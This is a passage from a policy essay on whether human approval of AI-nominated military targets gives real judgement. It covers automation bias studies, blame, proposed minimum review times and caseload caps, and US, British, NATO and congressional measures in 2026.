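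She has no objection to software that only gathers and displays information, because people then decide what might be a target. That distinction is harder to draw than she suggests, since software that shows an analyst 50 intercepts out of 50,000 is also filtering them. She also goes too far in claiming that machine-generated targets prevent officers from understanding the context. A folder can include the intercepts themselves, and an agency that reads them may notice the taxi firm. Her argument is strongest for dynamic targets, when nobody may have time to read the intercepts.

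The wording of a nomination can matter too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of the risks of using large language models in military decisions, cites psychological research in which people chose differently depending on whether the same facts were presented as a gain or a loss. Even if the score were a true probability, an officer might react differently to "91 per cent likely to be a command post" and "nine per cent likely to be something else". The psychological research covers decisions in general, so it does not show how often wording changes a decision to strike.

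Human Rights Watch argues that engineers can test these systems only partially before use, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. If nobody knows how often the software mistakes taxi offices for command posts in a particular province, the approving officer will not find out during a twenty-minute review.

With some machine-learning systems, nobody on the staff can tell a commander why the system identified a building as a headquarters. Defenders of existing doctrine can answer that commanders have always approved target folders that other people compiled, but those commanders could call in the analyst and ask.

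### Blame without control

A signature also determines who is held responsible for a mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator nearest a failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error.

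An officer who approves a machine nomination also relies on a screen that other people designed. According to The Cove, an Australian commander in a coalition answers to Australian law whatever targeting standard a partner uses, but Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 contains only principles and no operational standard yet. That commander could have to answer for a nomination from an ally's software without a national rule for checking it.

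Elish explains that certifiers treat an autopilot as working correctly if the pilot gets a specified time to take over in an emergency. People are bad at taking over suddenly, but when a pilot fails to do so, the failure can only be the pilot's under the certification rules. A twenty-minute minimum review time could shift blame to the reviewer in the same way. If the reviewer had the full twenty minutes and still approved the taxi office as a target, investigators might look no further than the reviewer. Defenders of discretion worry about the opposite, that an officer will cite the twenty minutes as a defence. In both cases, investigators may never ask who set the number of nominations or chose the features the software looks for.

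Elish does not think operators take the blame every time an automated system fails. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story came out. She expects operators to take the blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident, and a strike on a school would usually be one. Even then they may not, since some critics of the Iran campaign blamed over-reliance on AI.

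Elish writes about how the public, mainly in America, assigns blame, and does not discuss targeting or legal liability. The law of war deliberately makes commanders responsible, so an officer who has to answer for a strike is not necessarily a scapegoat. The unfairness arises when the officer lacked the means to judge, and one remedy is to provide them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, want regulators to consider what role the human should play and to stop "carelessly placing a human in the loop". Elish, too, treats the crumple zone as an opportunity for better design. The concept is a good warning against a badly designed approval step, but it does not show that a good one is impossible.

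### Checks under a policy of volume

Advocates of fixed minimums say that rules can stop haste from weakening checks. Their critics doubt that an army that buys software to strike more targets will write rules that prevent it from doing so. Human Rights Watch observes that armed forces value these systems for the scale and speed at which they produce nominations. The British army's ASGARD came with a promise to double the army's lethality. A rule that halved the output would defeat the purpose of buying the system, so the ministry has a reason to set the minimum low, allow exceptions or reduce what a review involves. Reviewers of Lavender's nominations in Gaza reportedly often confirmed only that the person was male, which can easily be done in 20 seconds.

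Overload can loosen a check without any bad faith, as when the Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional partly to spare the agencies.

Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that AI tends to produce more targets but not necessarily more accurate ones. A vehicle that moves oddly, or a building that houses both civilians and suspected fighters, can now be nominated as a target. Dorsey and Moffett cite an American claim of generating 1,000 targets an hour. No force could strike that many, so staff or software must rank them, and the ranking determines which nominations an officer sees.

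They also complain that states weigh civilian harm before doing enough to avoid it. An approval step built around a casualty estimate could run smoothly and still miss this problem. They include "more oversight" among the technical fixes that can leave the growth in targets unexamined. But they do not say that armies should never use AI, and Dorsey has recommended safeguards elsewhere, so the advocates and critics of approval checks overlap.

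Downey goes further in *The Alibi of AI* (2025) and argues that the demand for faster decisions has given humans a lesser role, and that predictions of possible violence serve to justify actual violence. This is a broad claim about how institutions behave, so it is hard to test against any single strike.

### Approval as reassurance

Even if approval does little to fix targeting, it may still affect how people see the strike. Villar cites research showing that people regard military action as legitimate when they think the fighters are taking due care to spare civilians. Software with a human approver appears to take more care than weapons that fire without a human. She argues that the resulting legitimacy is illusory if the approver cannot judge the target. *Humans in the Loop* calls a person used this way a "stand-in", someone whose presence proves that an institution has done something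 about the risks, whether or not they have any real power.

Companies can create the same impression. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Dorsey and a co-author argue in Opinio Juris that such red lines set a very low bar, because they draw attention away from the decision-support tools the same companies are helping to build.

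More elaborate checks could make the problem worse. A minister who can list review times, caps and red teams sounds more convincing than one who can only say that a human decides, whether or not the checks catch anything. But Villar offers no case in which an approval procedure led a parliament or a public to accept more strikes. She treats the turn to decision-support software as an attempt to win acceptance, though she acknowledges that armies also have a simpler reason to use it, since they collect more data than their staff can read.

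### Limits on tempo, on people as targets and on the systems

These critics prefer remedies that apply before a target reaches approval. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium until states have met its conditions, which include human control over speed and scale, predictable and explainable systems, and reliable data that were not gathered in breach of human rights. It argues that withdrawing a faulty system later is not enough, because by then the system would have been tested on real people.

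A cap on cases per reviewer does not limit the overall speed or scale of strikes. An army with enough reviewers could keep each one to 24 cases a shift and still approve thousands of strikes a day. Anyone who objects to the total needs a limit on it, and none of these critics has proposed a figure.

Guyot and Moyes, who also want a halt, say that future rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. The ICRC rules out relying on the software only when it is the sole basis. If a drone photograph confirms the antennas, the score is no longer the sole basis for striking the building, but people looked there mainly because the software had picked it out of a whole province. Guyot and Moyes also want people to be able to refuse the use of their personal data in these systems. Residents of a war zone can hardly stop an enemy army from intercepting their data,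 so the demand has more force against companies that hold it.

More than 200 groups and individuals issued a joint statement on 15 June 2026, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* calls on companies and states to stop providing AI systems for the military "kill chain". The signatories argue that there are "currently no technical or procedural fixes" that would prevent the harm, as quoted by The Canary, a British news site. They also want companies to stop supplying decision-support systems for human targeting, and states to stop using AI tools in military targeting at all, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

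A ban limited to human targets would still allow software to nominate the command post, although people would be inside it. A ban on all AI in targeting would prohibit that nomination, but also Palantir's tool for finding schools and homes near a target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects that criticism of "AI" usually lumps together very different systems, and the objection applies here. The Human Rights Watch version of the ban concerns AI as the basis for a decision, so it would probably still allow Palantir's tool.

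None of this is close to becoming law. Arms Control Today reports that the options at the June talks in Geneva ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus, Russia opposed any binding measure and the United States did not attend. Action on autonomous weapons has far more support. According to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution on them in October 2026.

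### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

One reply is that even a weak check stops some strikes, and abolishing it because it is imperfect would save nobody. A tired reviewer who catches one in ten taxi offices wrongly nominated as targets still saves that office and the people in it. Slowing the machine down can also help, and *Humans in the Loop* lists this "friction" among the useful roles a person can play.

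Critics argue that an approval check can fail to reduce wrong strikes if it leads officials to accept more strikes overall. Suppose the software makes 100 nominations a day, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers stop 3 of the 10, so 7 wrong strikes go ahead. If ministers and lawyers then accept 200 nominations a day because a review is in place, and the error rate and the share of errors caught stay the same, 14 wrong strikes go ahead, compared with 10 at the original volume without review. In general, a check that stops a share *c* of the wrong strikes lowers their number only if the volume of nominations grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *c*), which in this example means fewer than about 143 a day.

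This argument holds only if the check causes the increase in nominations. If the army would have doubled its nominations anyway, removing the review would raise wrong strikes from 14 to 20. The calculation also leaves out the genuine targets that the extra strikes destroy, and the mistakes that human analysts would have made without the software. Guyot and Moyes would give little weight to such benefits, because in their view there have so far been more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

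A limit on total volume mostly removes the dilemma. If the force is limited to 100 nominations a day, the three stopped strikes are a clear gain. The critics therefore have good reason to oppose checks only when governments offer them in place of limits.

### Evidence that would count against this view

An army could test the claim that approval comes too late by planting false nominations, such as known civilian buildings with plausible folders, among the real ones. If reviewers caught most of them at wartime speed, the evidence would be less fixed than Villar thinks. The refusal rate alone would settle little, because it depends on both the quality of the software and the attentiveness of the officers. Investigators would also have to find out what the refused targets were.

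The critics' argument about volume would be wrong for a force that tightened its checks, kept them through an intense campaign and struck fewer wrong targets in total. Their argument about blame would be weaker if inquiries into wrong strikes extended to the designers and the commanders who set the tempo, as well as the officer who approved the strike. Researchers could test the claim about legitimacy by describing the same campaign to two groups of people, mentioning an approval procedure to only one, and comparing how many strikes each group would accept.

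Armies hold most of the other evidence. Human Rights Watch and the June signatories want states to disclose how they use AI in targeting, and disclosure would also let others test the critics' own claims.

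## Which safeguards are in force, and where

American procedure includes parts of several of the six safeguards, but the Pentagon wrote nearly all of them and can change or waive them without asking Congress. The law of war adds two duties that serve some of the same purposes.

The table sorts safeguards into four kinds. A binding rule is a treaty or statute that a military force cannot set aside on its own. Guidance is doctrine, instructions and departmental policy. It binds the staff who work under it, but the department can rewrite it. Routine practice is what staff usually do, whether or not a published text requires it. A proposal is a safeguard that has not yet taken effect.

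| Safeguard | United States, current policy | Bills in Congress, 2026 | Britain, the Netherlands and other states party to Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | None in the Joint Chiefs' vetting standards | None found | None in the protocol |
| Cap on cases per reviewer | Guidance, for batches only: about 20 candidates per vetting session, or more with a justification | None found | None in the protocol |
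| Independent corroboration | Guidance, in part: four agencies can check a folder, but vetting is optional. Routine practice, at times: several independent sources | Proposal, in part: further human review of uncertain outputs | Binding rule, in part: do everything feasible to verify the target |
| Last look | Guidance: identification continues until the engagement ends | Proposal, in part: a commander or operator can stop the use of force | Binding rule, in part: cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military |
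| Dissent channel | Guidance, for the four agencies only: an agency that objects must give its reasons | Proposal, in part: training to question or override the software | Routine practice in coalitions: a national officer can refuse strikes by that country's forces |
| Red team | Guidance, with few staff left to carry it out | None found | None in the protocol |

Both binding rules depend on circumstances, and the second applies only once a mistake "becomes apparent", which is less likely if nobody is checking for one. Israel has not published its approval procedure, so accounts of its safeguards rest on press reports and statements by its military.

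### American policy on civilian harm

Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. A year earlier, an American drone had killed ten civilians in Kabul, and the Air Force's inspector general had attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The plan treated misidentified targets as a distinct problem and directed commands to reduce cognitive bias in targeting and to use red teams to do so. It also provided for civilian environment teams of intelligence analysts, engineers and specialists in local populations and infrastructure, who advise commanders on how people live around a target and how a strike would affect them. In December 2023, the Pentagon made the plan standing policy through Instruction 3000.17.

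Neither text is mainly about software, but both suit targets nominated by algorithms. A red team reviewing the supposed command post could ask what else in the town has antennas, constant radio traffic and cars outside. A civilian environment team might already know about the taxi firm. The Pentagon stated in the plan that the law did not require these measures, so a command that skips the red team violates policy but not the law of war.

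Since early 2025 the Trump administration has removed most of the people who did this work. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the written policy remains intact but its resources have "drastically diminished", and NPR reported a 90 percent cut. The instruction alone is therefore not good evidence that American commands routinely run red teams.

The cuts also affect the reviews that follow a strike, and Just Security expects the growing volume of AI-enabled operations to strain those reviews further. This matters for approval too, because if nobody learns that a building was a taxi office, nobody can correct the software that nominated it or the reviewers who approved it.

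### The directive on autonomy in weapons

A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons. Issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive to the congressional defence committees, with the weapon concerned, the reason and the expected duration. The Institute for Law & AI lists this as one of the act's notable AI provisions. The reporting rule is binding, but it does not stop the Pentagon from granting waivers.

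The directive's larger limit for machine nomination is that it covers weapons but not decision-support software. In the invented case, it could apply to the missile that hits the building but not to the software that put the building on the list. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to planning software would be a "big change". In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, he contrasts conventional planning, where many specialists check one another, with AI whose reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Conventional planning therefore had some unwritten safeguards, which software can remove without breaking any rule.

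### Britain, the Netherlands, NATO and the United Nations

British and Dutch policy also grew largely out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI sets out five ethical principles and calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, an internal directive from 2024, explains how defence staff should apply the principles and manage the risks of AI projects. The Dutch government supports banning weapons that cannot remain under human control and regulating the rest. The officer who approves the supposed command post is involved and in control in a formal sense, so these phrases are little help in judging whether the approval was a formality.

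In coalition air campaigns, a national officer, often called a red card holder, can refuse a mission for that country's aircraft if it would breach the country's law or rules of engagement. This gives allies a real but limited way to dissent, because the officer depends on what the coalition shares about the target, and a refusal does not stop another member from striking it.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles and NATO's targeting doctrine are guidance for its members.

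The international texts are more general still. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking states for their views. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. Their 2024 declaration, the *Blueprint for Action*, calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The United States endorsed it but China did not, and neither endorsed the declaration of the 2026 summit in Spain. None of these texts prevents a state from letting its analysts approve a nomination in 20 seconds.

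### Six Senate bills

American senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. They timed the bills for the annual defence act, which authorises Pentagon programmes and sets much of the Pentagon's policy.

| Bill | Sponsors | Provision closest to the six safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Sorts AI systems by how much human judgement they need |
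| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | Operators assess whether outputs comply with American and international law |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans three uses, including lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Sends uncertain or anomalous outputs to further human review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Keeps records of targeting decisions and writes the civilian harm office into law |
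| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton | Studies how AI affects the people who use it |

The extra review in Gillibrand's provision would help only with nominations that the system or its operator recognises as doubtful. The taxi office mistaken for a command post has a score of 91 and an accurate photograph of antennas, so it would probably go through without that review.

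Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring the legal judgement that advocates of minimum checks want, because an operator would have to consider whether acting on an output would be lawful. It would also make a designated commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". The words "class of engagements" would let one commander answer for a whole category of strikes without having considered each one.

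Slotkin's bill contains the most measurable standard. The Secretary of Defense could waive its ban on autonomous weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system made no more errors than a trained human operator. The standard would not have applied to the targeting system Maven, which proposes targets to people and is not an autonomous weapon. Early versions of Maven would not have met it. According to Just Security, they identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent of the time in snow.

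Kelly's bill would require a civilian harm office inside the Pentagon's policy staff. That would make it harder for a defense secretary to abolish the office, but would not by itself ensure that the office is staffed. This provision is unconnected to the bill's rules on AI.

His other bill, written with Cotton, may be more useful for setting numerical limits, though it sets none itself. It would require the Pentagon to study under what conditions AI improves or degrades human performance, and in which jobs this matters most. If the researchers tested target analysts at different workloads, the results could support a minimum review time or a cap on workload.

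### The defence bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act on 10 June. The draft's AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted them into the main text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) that Kelly presented his contribution as a guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force.

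Section 1647 reaches further than the present directive because it covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The section defines this as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, to ensure that it complies with the law, and to understand the weapon's operational context. Systems would have to record target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, each with its own level of human judgement, and record failures and near misses in a central repository.

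The definition fits a weapon better than it fits a nomination. Decision-support software does not use force, so the officer can always "terminate" by declining to sign. An officer who signs a hundred nominations without reading them still has that power. The requirement to understand the operational context is more demanding, but it covers only the context of the weapon system. An officer could meet it by knowing how a missile behaves in a town, without knowing that the building is a taxi office.

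The Senate draft also requires training in how to question, override or disengage the software's outputs. No other text comes closer to creating a dissent channel, but the draft does not require superiors to answer or record an analyst's objection. Section 1653 separately requires the Secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would test whether systems work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress passed both the testing requirement and the cut, the requirement could be in force without enough staff to carry it out, like the instruction on civilian harm.

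Section 1524 of the House bill is less detailed but addresses decision support more directly. It would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. An earlier summary by the committee's cyber and information technology subcommittee listed planning, target development, weaponeering (the matching of weapons to targets) and engagement recommendation. The software in the invented case would clearly fall within this list. The updated policy would have to cover human responsibility, intervention, training, testing and audit, and set constraints for each category of system, but the Pentagon would write the content.

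Neither section was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it in protest at the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Committee staff began merging the two texts in September, although the Senate had not passed its version.

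On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards passing a package that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might include the defence bill. He said the text could appear that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Iran was still the obstacle. Senate Democrats led by Tammy Duckworth wanted to bar money for offensive operations there, while Tom Cole, the House appropriations chair, ruled out any restriction that the president opposed (Jewish Insider, 2026, *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding*).

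Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) does not list AI among the bill's major disputes, which range from total spending to foreign shipbuilding. This is a mildly good sign for the AI provisions, since nobody seems to be holding up the bill over them. Negotiators can still merge the two chambers' versions of the provisions, weaken them or drop them. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has also said he is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

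### Why no bill sets a review time or a caseload

Part of the reason is that the bills focus on autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force, whereas a review time would matter most during target development, when an analyst first opens the folder. Most of the bills also protect the human's authority without specifying the conditions for using it. According to Just Security, they leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and none of them deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations.

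Politics probably explains some of this too. The American military tends to resist restrictions on the pace or scale of its operations, and the Senate committee, while adding safeguards, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technology. A general demand for human responsibility is compatible with that aim, but a limit of 24 nominations per analyst per shift would make it harder to achieve, because a command that wanted more nominations would need more analysts. A provision that slowed strikes would also have been harder for the Republican majority to accept.

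There is a reasonable argument against setting a minimum review time in statute, because only another act of Congress could change it. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he expects it to be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. The minimum could also become too short if better software made mistakes that took longer to find. Nobody has published evidence for a particular figure, so a senator who proposed twenty minutes would have trouble defending it against ten.

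Congress could order the Pentagon to set a review time and a caseload for each category of system, rather than choosing the figures itself. It could also require the Pentagon to publish the figures or give them to the defence committees, and to report every waiver, as it must already do for Directive 3000.09. The figures could be set for the Senate's two tiers and the House's categories. Without such an order, the Pentagon has less reason to set them, and it has gone without a clear definition of "appropriate" human judgement since 2012.

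The record-keeping rules could supply some of the missing evidence. Section 1647 would preserve the data and logic behind a nomination, and Kelly's bill would keep records of targeting decisions. If those records also showed when a reviewer opened the folder, what the reviewer looked at and when the approval came, the committees could compare review times with strikes that later proved mistaken. Just Security finds little guidance in the bills on what information the military must keep, so review times could easily go unrecorded.

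## Whether minimum review times and caseload caps produce real judgement

A review rule can control the time available before someone must decide, the time a reviewer spends on the nomination, or the work the reviewer does in that time. Advocates of minimum checks care most about the work, but time is much easier to measure. The only published proposal that contains a number controls just the time available before a decision.

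### The five-second floor

A report by Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, published on 29 April 2026, proposes that Congress require by law a minimum of five seconds between recommendation and attack. An operational commander could waive the minimum if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for covert action.

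Some defensive systems would be exempt because an incoming round leaves no time to think. Viteznik's examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, and the systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells seconds after radar detects them. The default minimum review time would apply to attacks on people or on platforms such as ships and vehicles when the engagement is not time-critical, and commanders could always require a longer review.

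A minimum review time would mainly affect autonomous weapons. A weapon that fires immediately on its own recommendation would need a waiver or an exemption, so anyone who wanted to remove the human would have to justify it. The exact length of the minimum matters little for that purpose.

In the Americans for Responsible Innovation report, Viteznik calls time "necessary but insufficient" for judgement, so she doesn't rely on five seconds alone. She also asks for training, screens that show the basis of a recommendation, and commanders who expect scrutiny. She would make suppliers disclose, before a contract, the gaps in a system's training data and the conditions in which it is likely to perform badly. An analyst looking at the supposed command post could then put less trust in the score of 91 if the training data came from another country.

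The group has kept pressing Congress. In June its president and the heads of two other organisations asked the armed services committees to keep humans in control of lethal decisions (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*).

### Where the number comes from

Viteznik explains the five-second figure in a shorter article for Americans for Responsible Innovation. She argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. But she also cites military research in which delays of roughly ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify forces correctly. Five seconds lies between the three-second minimum and the ten-second delay.

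The evidence for the lower limit on review time comes largely from studies of drivers. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) studied how quickly someone in a self-driving car could take back control. They showed 34 people aged 20 to 31 animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Accuracy about the number of cars showed no clear improvement beyond about 7 seconds, and accuracy about their positions showed none beyond about 12. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

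Viteznik's claim of diminishing returns after seven seconds therefore fits the results for the number of cars better than those for their speeds. The three-second limit has some support, since participants placed cars in the correct lane about as well after three-second clips as after longer ones. But Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general figure, because the time a driver needs depends heavily on how complicated the traffic is. They add that their experiment mainly tested perception and required no driving decisions, so it may understate the time needed.

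Other driver studies support a range of figures, which make five seconds a low minimum even for driving. In one simulator study that Lu and colleagues cite, drivers with five or eight seconds' warning handled a hazard much more safely than drivers with two. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, and found that drivers needed at least eight to detect a possible pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. *Take over!*, a later study using video clips, estimates that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds.

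The upper limit has a different problem. A moving tank's old position misleads an operator because the tank has moved, not because the operator took ten seconds to think. The command post is a building and stays in place, so its position does not go out of date in the same way, although the people inside may leave.

Viteznik's main combat example also suggests that five seconds is short. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, which Viteznik concludes was too little time to override the system. She concedes that a five-second minimum would not have solved the problem, but thinks it could make a solution possible.

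### Applying the floor to a nomination

Viteznik wrote the rule for the moment before a weapon engages. For the supposed command post, five seconds would pass while the folder waited in a queue.

Her article begins with an invented naval officer who sees a 94 per cent confidence score on an approaching attack craft. The officer has no time to ask whether the radio signal really comes from the vessel in the picture, or whether the training data included that type of hull from that angle. Five seconds would not be long enough to answer either question. The analyst who suspects a taxi office has similar questions, and has to read intercepts or telephone somebody to answer them. Driver studies cannot show how long that should take.

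A longer minimum would help only if it controlled the right thing, as these invented rules show.

| What the rule controls | Example | How a reviewer could comply without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | No strike until 20 minutes after the nomination | Open the folder just before the deadline |
| Time spent | The approval button stays locked until the folder has been open for 20 minutes | Open several folders at once, or do something else until the button unlocks |
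| Work done | The reviewer writes down another possible explanation for the evidence | Paste the same sentence into every folder |

A rule on time available is weakest when nominations arrive in batches. If the software produces 100 at once, the same 20 minutes cover all of them, and a single reviewer would average 12 seconds on each, even using the whole period. Asking reviewers whether they had enough time would not reliably expose the problem. In the Delft driving experiment, people who felt short of time did not necessarily perform worse, so a reviewer's feeling of having had enough time may be an equally poor guide to performance.

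Locking the approval button for a minimum time prevents reviewers from approving targets in batches only if they can open one folder at a time. Otherwise, they can let the time run on several folders at once. Even with that restriction, a reviewer could spend 20 minutes looking at an accurate photograph of a site's antennas without judging whether the site should be attacked.

A rule about how reviewers work can require them to record something an inspector can check, such as their own conclusion before they see the software's score. The inspector could then see how often reviewers disagreed with the software and how often they changed their conclusion to match it.

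Congress has been considering a looser requirement. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), H.R. 9729, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled systems. Because of the word "or", approval alone could satisfy that clause, even if little review went into it.

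### Making people decide before they see the answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which most people deferred to a machine's view even after forming their own, which should have given them a basis for disagreeing.

Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them it could make mistakes. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

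| | First experiment (laboratory) | Second experiment (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of the first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. Less confident participants were more likely to change their answer. Participants were also somewhat less willing to abandon a civilian identification than an enemy one, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

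These figures can't show whether deciding first reduces deference, because every group in Holbrook and colleagues' study answered before seeing the robot's advice. Participants with unlimited time also had nothing new to examine, because the marked image had gone and they had only their memory of it. An analyst with the original intercepts could use the time to check. The participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

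Forced deliberation has worked in a less serious setting, planning healthy meals. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), cited by Holbrook and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A command that let its analysts choose their own screens might therefore lose the protection fairly quickly.

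Deciding first can also make people attached to their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, an experiment with AI-assisted assessment of tissue images, pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the software was right. If an analyst had already decided that the building was a command post, the same reluctance could lead them to dismiss a correct warning about the taxi firm.

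The pathologists' reluctance seems to conflict with how Holbrook's participants behaved. Expertise may explain the difference, since the pathologists were doing a familiar job and Holbrook's participants were guessing about pictures they only half remembered. If so, deciding first would protect best when reviewers already know the subject, and a newly trained analyst would need more than an instruction to write down a view.

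### Time pressure and experience

*Stuck on Suggestions* measured automation bias at about 7 per cent and also tested time pressure. Under time pressure the pathologists relied more heavily on the software, and its mistakes appeared to do more damage. But their performance also dropped markedly when they were rushed and had no software, and the drop was less evident when they had AI assistance. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore do better with the software than without it while being less able to catch its errors. That result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about discretion.

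Extra time seems to help most in difficult cases. A 1988 study of radiologists, which the Delft researchers cite, compared a quarter-second glimpse with unlimited viewing. Detection of obvious cancers rose from 70 to 98 per cent, and of subtle ones from 30 to 74 per cent. This supports a minimum review time that varies by target, although the taxi office would look like an easy case. The study did not distinguish between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, because unlimited viewing covers both.

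Military evidence comes mostly from surveys. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to the software could therefore make analysts trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers offered no hypothesis about time pressure because they considered it well established that time pressure increases automation bias.

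*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same experiment to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is encouraging for defenders of discretion, who rely on trained officers. But the cadets were volunteers earning a small course credit, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The survey also took a median of only 12 minutes, so it cannot show how officers behave after reviewing a hundred nominations in a shift.

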